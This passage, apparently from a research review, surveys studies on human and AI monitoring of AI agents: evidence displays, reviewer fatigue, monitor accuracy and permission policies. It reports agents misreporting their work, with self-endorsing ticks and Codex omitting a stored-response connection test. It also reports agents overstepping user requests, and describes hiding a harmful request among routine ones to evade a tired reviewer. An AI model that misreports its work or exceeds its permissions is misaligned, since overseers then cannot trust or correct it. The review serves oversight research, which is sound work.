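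The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they did not publicly commit to it before collecting the data. The ledger also failed to help with some of the cases that motivated it. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such cases, and that a diagram of the chain might work better.

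Reviewers saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues call for a further study with wrong or incomplete ones, because a confident summary could cause the over-reliance it is meant to prevent.

A separate test, with different cases and no human reviewers, measured how often the monitor itself is right. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide the other 6. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless requests. Reviewers with the ledger stopped 76% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones, while the monitor flagged 89% and 4%. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but it suggests that the monitor's verdict, which the experiment withheld from reviewers, might often have been better than their own decisions.

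Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations itself and send people the cases where evidence is missing. Such cases could be common. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and blocking every undecided case cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed to 76.7%.

### When the process looks reasonable

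Developers often show people the agent's trace, its own account of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied three groups of 12 employees at a large technology firm who used traces from Magentic-UI. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser.

The first group ran tasks with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

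The second group judged finished work using three experimental summaries: a flowchart of the agent's process, a cited summary that linked the answer to screenshots, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

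In the last study, the researchers combined the specification with links into the trace. They compared this display with the original one, using balanced sets of tasks and new participants.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
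| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. Participants found errors faster, but with so few people, the intervals for speed and overall confidence both include zero. Only the interval for the rise in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer excludes zero, and it barely does. The study is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it gives good reason not to treat confidence or speed as evidence of such a gain.

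Unlike the ledger, the new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross. These marks followed the agent's own account even where that account was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Each tick was in effect a small verdict from the agent under review.

People may not notice how little they have checked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the defect caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others found evidence of it but misread it. This is a reason for an approval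 screen to show the effect of an action rather than leave the reviewer to investigate.

### Organising the evidence before the monitor reads it

A monitor can also lose track of events in a long trace. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that arranges the trace before the monitor reads it. The program keeps the source of every message, command and result. It groups those that belong to the same activity, such as a user's demand, the agent's action and its response, and then connects related activities. The program uses fixed rules and no language model, so the monitor interprets the trace only after it has been arranged.

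The researchers tested three language models as monitors. One test used real coding sessions, half of which contained a decision the agent should have brought to the user's attention. The researchers identified these decisions from the users' later objections, which the monitors didn't see. For another test, they changed what a program did in ways its existing tests failed to catch. Each test had 50 cases with something to report and 50 without. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

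| Monitor | Real sessions, raw record | Real sessions, organised | Changed programs, raw record | Changed programs, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90%, 88% | 94%, 84% | 84%, 52% | 86%, 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50%, 40% | 58%, 30% | 86%, 38% | 88%, 22% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46%, 36% | 54%, 16% | 72%, 24% | 76%, 12% |

Organising the evidence raised detection in all nine comparisons, which include a further test on missing requirements, and lowered false alarms in eight. Because both rates improved, the monitors had become more sensitive, rather than just changing their threshold for raising an alarm. On the real sessions, GLM-5.3's $d'$, a measure of sensitivity, rose from about 0.26 to 1.10.

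That is still far below the 2.93 of the monitor in the earlier worked example. If 1 session in 100 contained a decision worth reporting, then in 10,000 sessions GLM-5.3 with organised evidence would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag 1,584. That is about 29 false alarms for every correct flag, compared with about 77 when it has the raw record. The experiment did not test whether the reports help a person decide. In five illustrative cases, Sun and colleagues connected their program to Codex, which then disclosed problems it had otherwise left out, such as a connection test that had only reused a stored response.

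### The hours it takes to read the flags

If the 10,000 actions in the earlier example are one day's work, someone has to read 585 flagged requests a day. At the median times from the ledger experiment, this would take

$$585 \times 16.3\ \text{s} \approx 2\ \text{h}\ 39\ \text{min} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 585 \times 33.2\ \text{s} \approx 5\ \text{h}\ 24\ \text{min}$$

with the short prompt and the ledger respectively. The full log would take about 6 hours and 16 minutes. The true totals would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median.

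Suppose the judge also approved and refused requests at the rates in that experiment. With the short prompt, about 50 of the 90 harmful actions would get through and the judge would refuse 41 harmless ones. With the ledger, about 22 harmful actions would get through and the judge would refuse 70 harmless ones. If a missed harmful action again counts as 10 and a wrongful refusal as 1, the total loss, including the 10 harmful actions that the monitor cleared, is about 636 with the short prompt and 388 with the ledger. Refusing all 585 requests unread gives a loss of 595, so the judge would spend more than two and a half hours on short prompts and do worse than by reading nothing. Reading the ledgers would take another 2 hours and 45 minutes and stop about 28 more harmful actions, or one for every six extra minutes. These figures are rough because half of the requests in the experiment were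 harmful, compared with 15% of the flags here.

Monitors at large developers flag far more than people can read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At 33.2 seconds each, reading them all would take 922 hours, the working week of 23 people, and a transcript usually takes much longer to read than a single request. Almost none of these flags reach a person, so choosing which ones to pass on matters at least as much as choosing what to show.

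A person who does read hundreds of requests may stop reading them carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this by letting the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depend on $\ell$, the number of requests reviewed so far:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big).$$

The reviewer catches every harmful action up to a capacity of $C$ requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls with each request until it reaches 20%, which happens at the 90th request if the capacity is 50. If the 90 harmful actions were spread evenly over the day's 585 flags, one such reviewer would catch only about 27 of them. Twelve reviewers with fewer than 50 flags each would catch them all.

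In Turan's simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, sending every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 50 let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the monitor forwarded most routine actions, 50 filler actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success.

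Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows the effects of such fatigue, not how strong fatigue is. Anthropic's August study provides real evidence, since its testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But these reviewers also took longer to respond, and they may have had good reason to trust the agents more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said time and fatigue affected how closely they watched an agent.

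Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Letting people set standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Yet people who could set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under the standing rules, a person had explicitly approved 133. The designs differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference in blocking is unclear, and 18 actions are probably too few for much fatigue to develop.

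Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had three language-model reviewers label the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or forbidden, after telling one to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The label can therefore depend heavily on the reviewer's tolerance for risk, though human reviewers could agree more or less than these models did. When reviewers disagree, the user's own restriction gives them a common standard, which is a reason to show it word for word, as the ledger does.

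### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments shows whether a person judging an agent's actions should see a verdict, evidence, a rationale or some combination. Hossain and colleagues varied the evidence and its arrangement, but showed neither a verdict nor a rationale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the ticks, explanations and links all at once. Sun and colleagues tested monitors without human judges, and Yan compared whole permission systems. Jain and colleagues came closest by varying combinations of evidence, reasoning and judgment. However, their raters were checking facts, and selected evidence was the only display that clearly helped them.

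No published study appears to have varied the verdict, evidence and rationale separately while keeping the monitor and the set of agent actions the same. Such a study would need eight displays, ranging from the request alone to the request with all three parts. The monitor would have to produce all three parts for every action beforehand, so that the displays differed only in which parts the judge saw. The actions would have to include enough cases where the monitor is wrong to measure over-reliance, and some where the harm depends on several earlier steps.

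An experiment that tested all eight combinations of rationale, verdict and evidence would also have to be larger than the ledger experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful approvals from 32.5% to 24.2% requires about 455 harmful requests in each of two groups, compared with the 120 that Hossain and colleagues had. In the larger experiment, each part would be shown to half of the participants. If every decision were independent, about 152 people with six harmful requests each would be enough to measure the average effect of each part. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher. Finding out whether a rationale is safer when the evidence appears beside it would take still more people.
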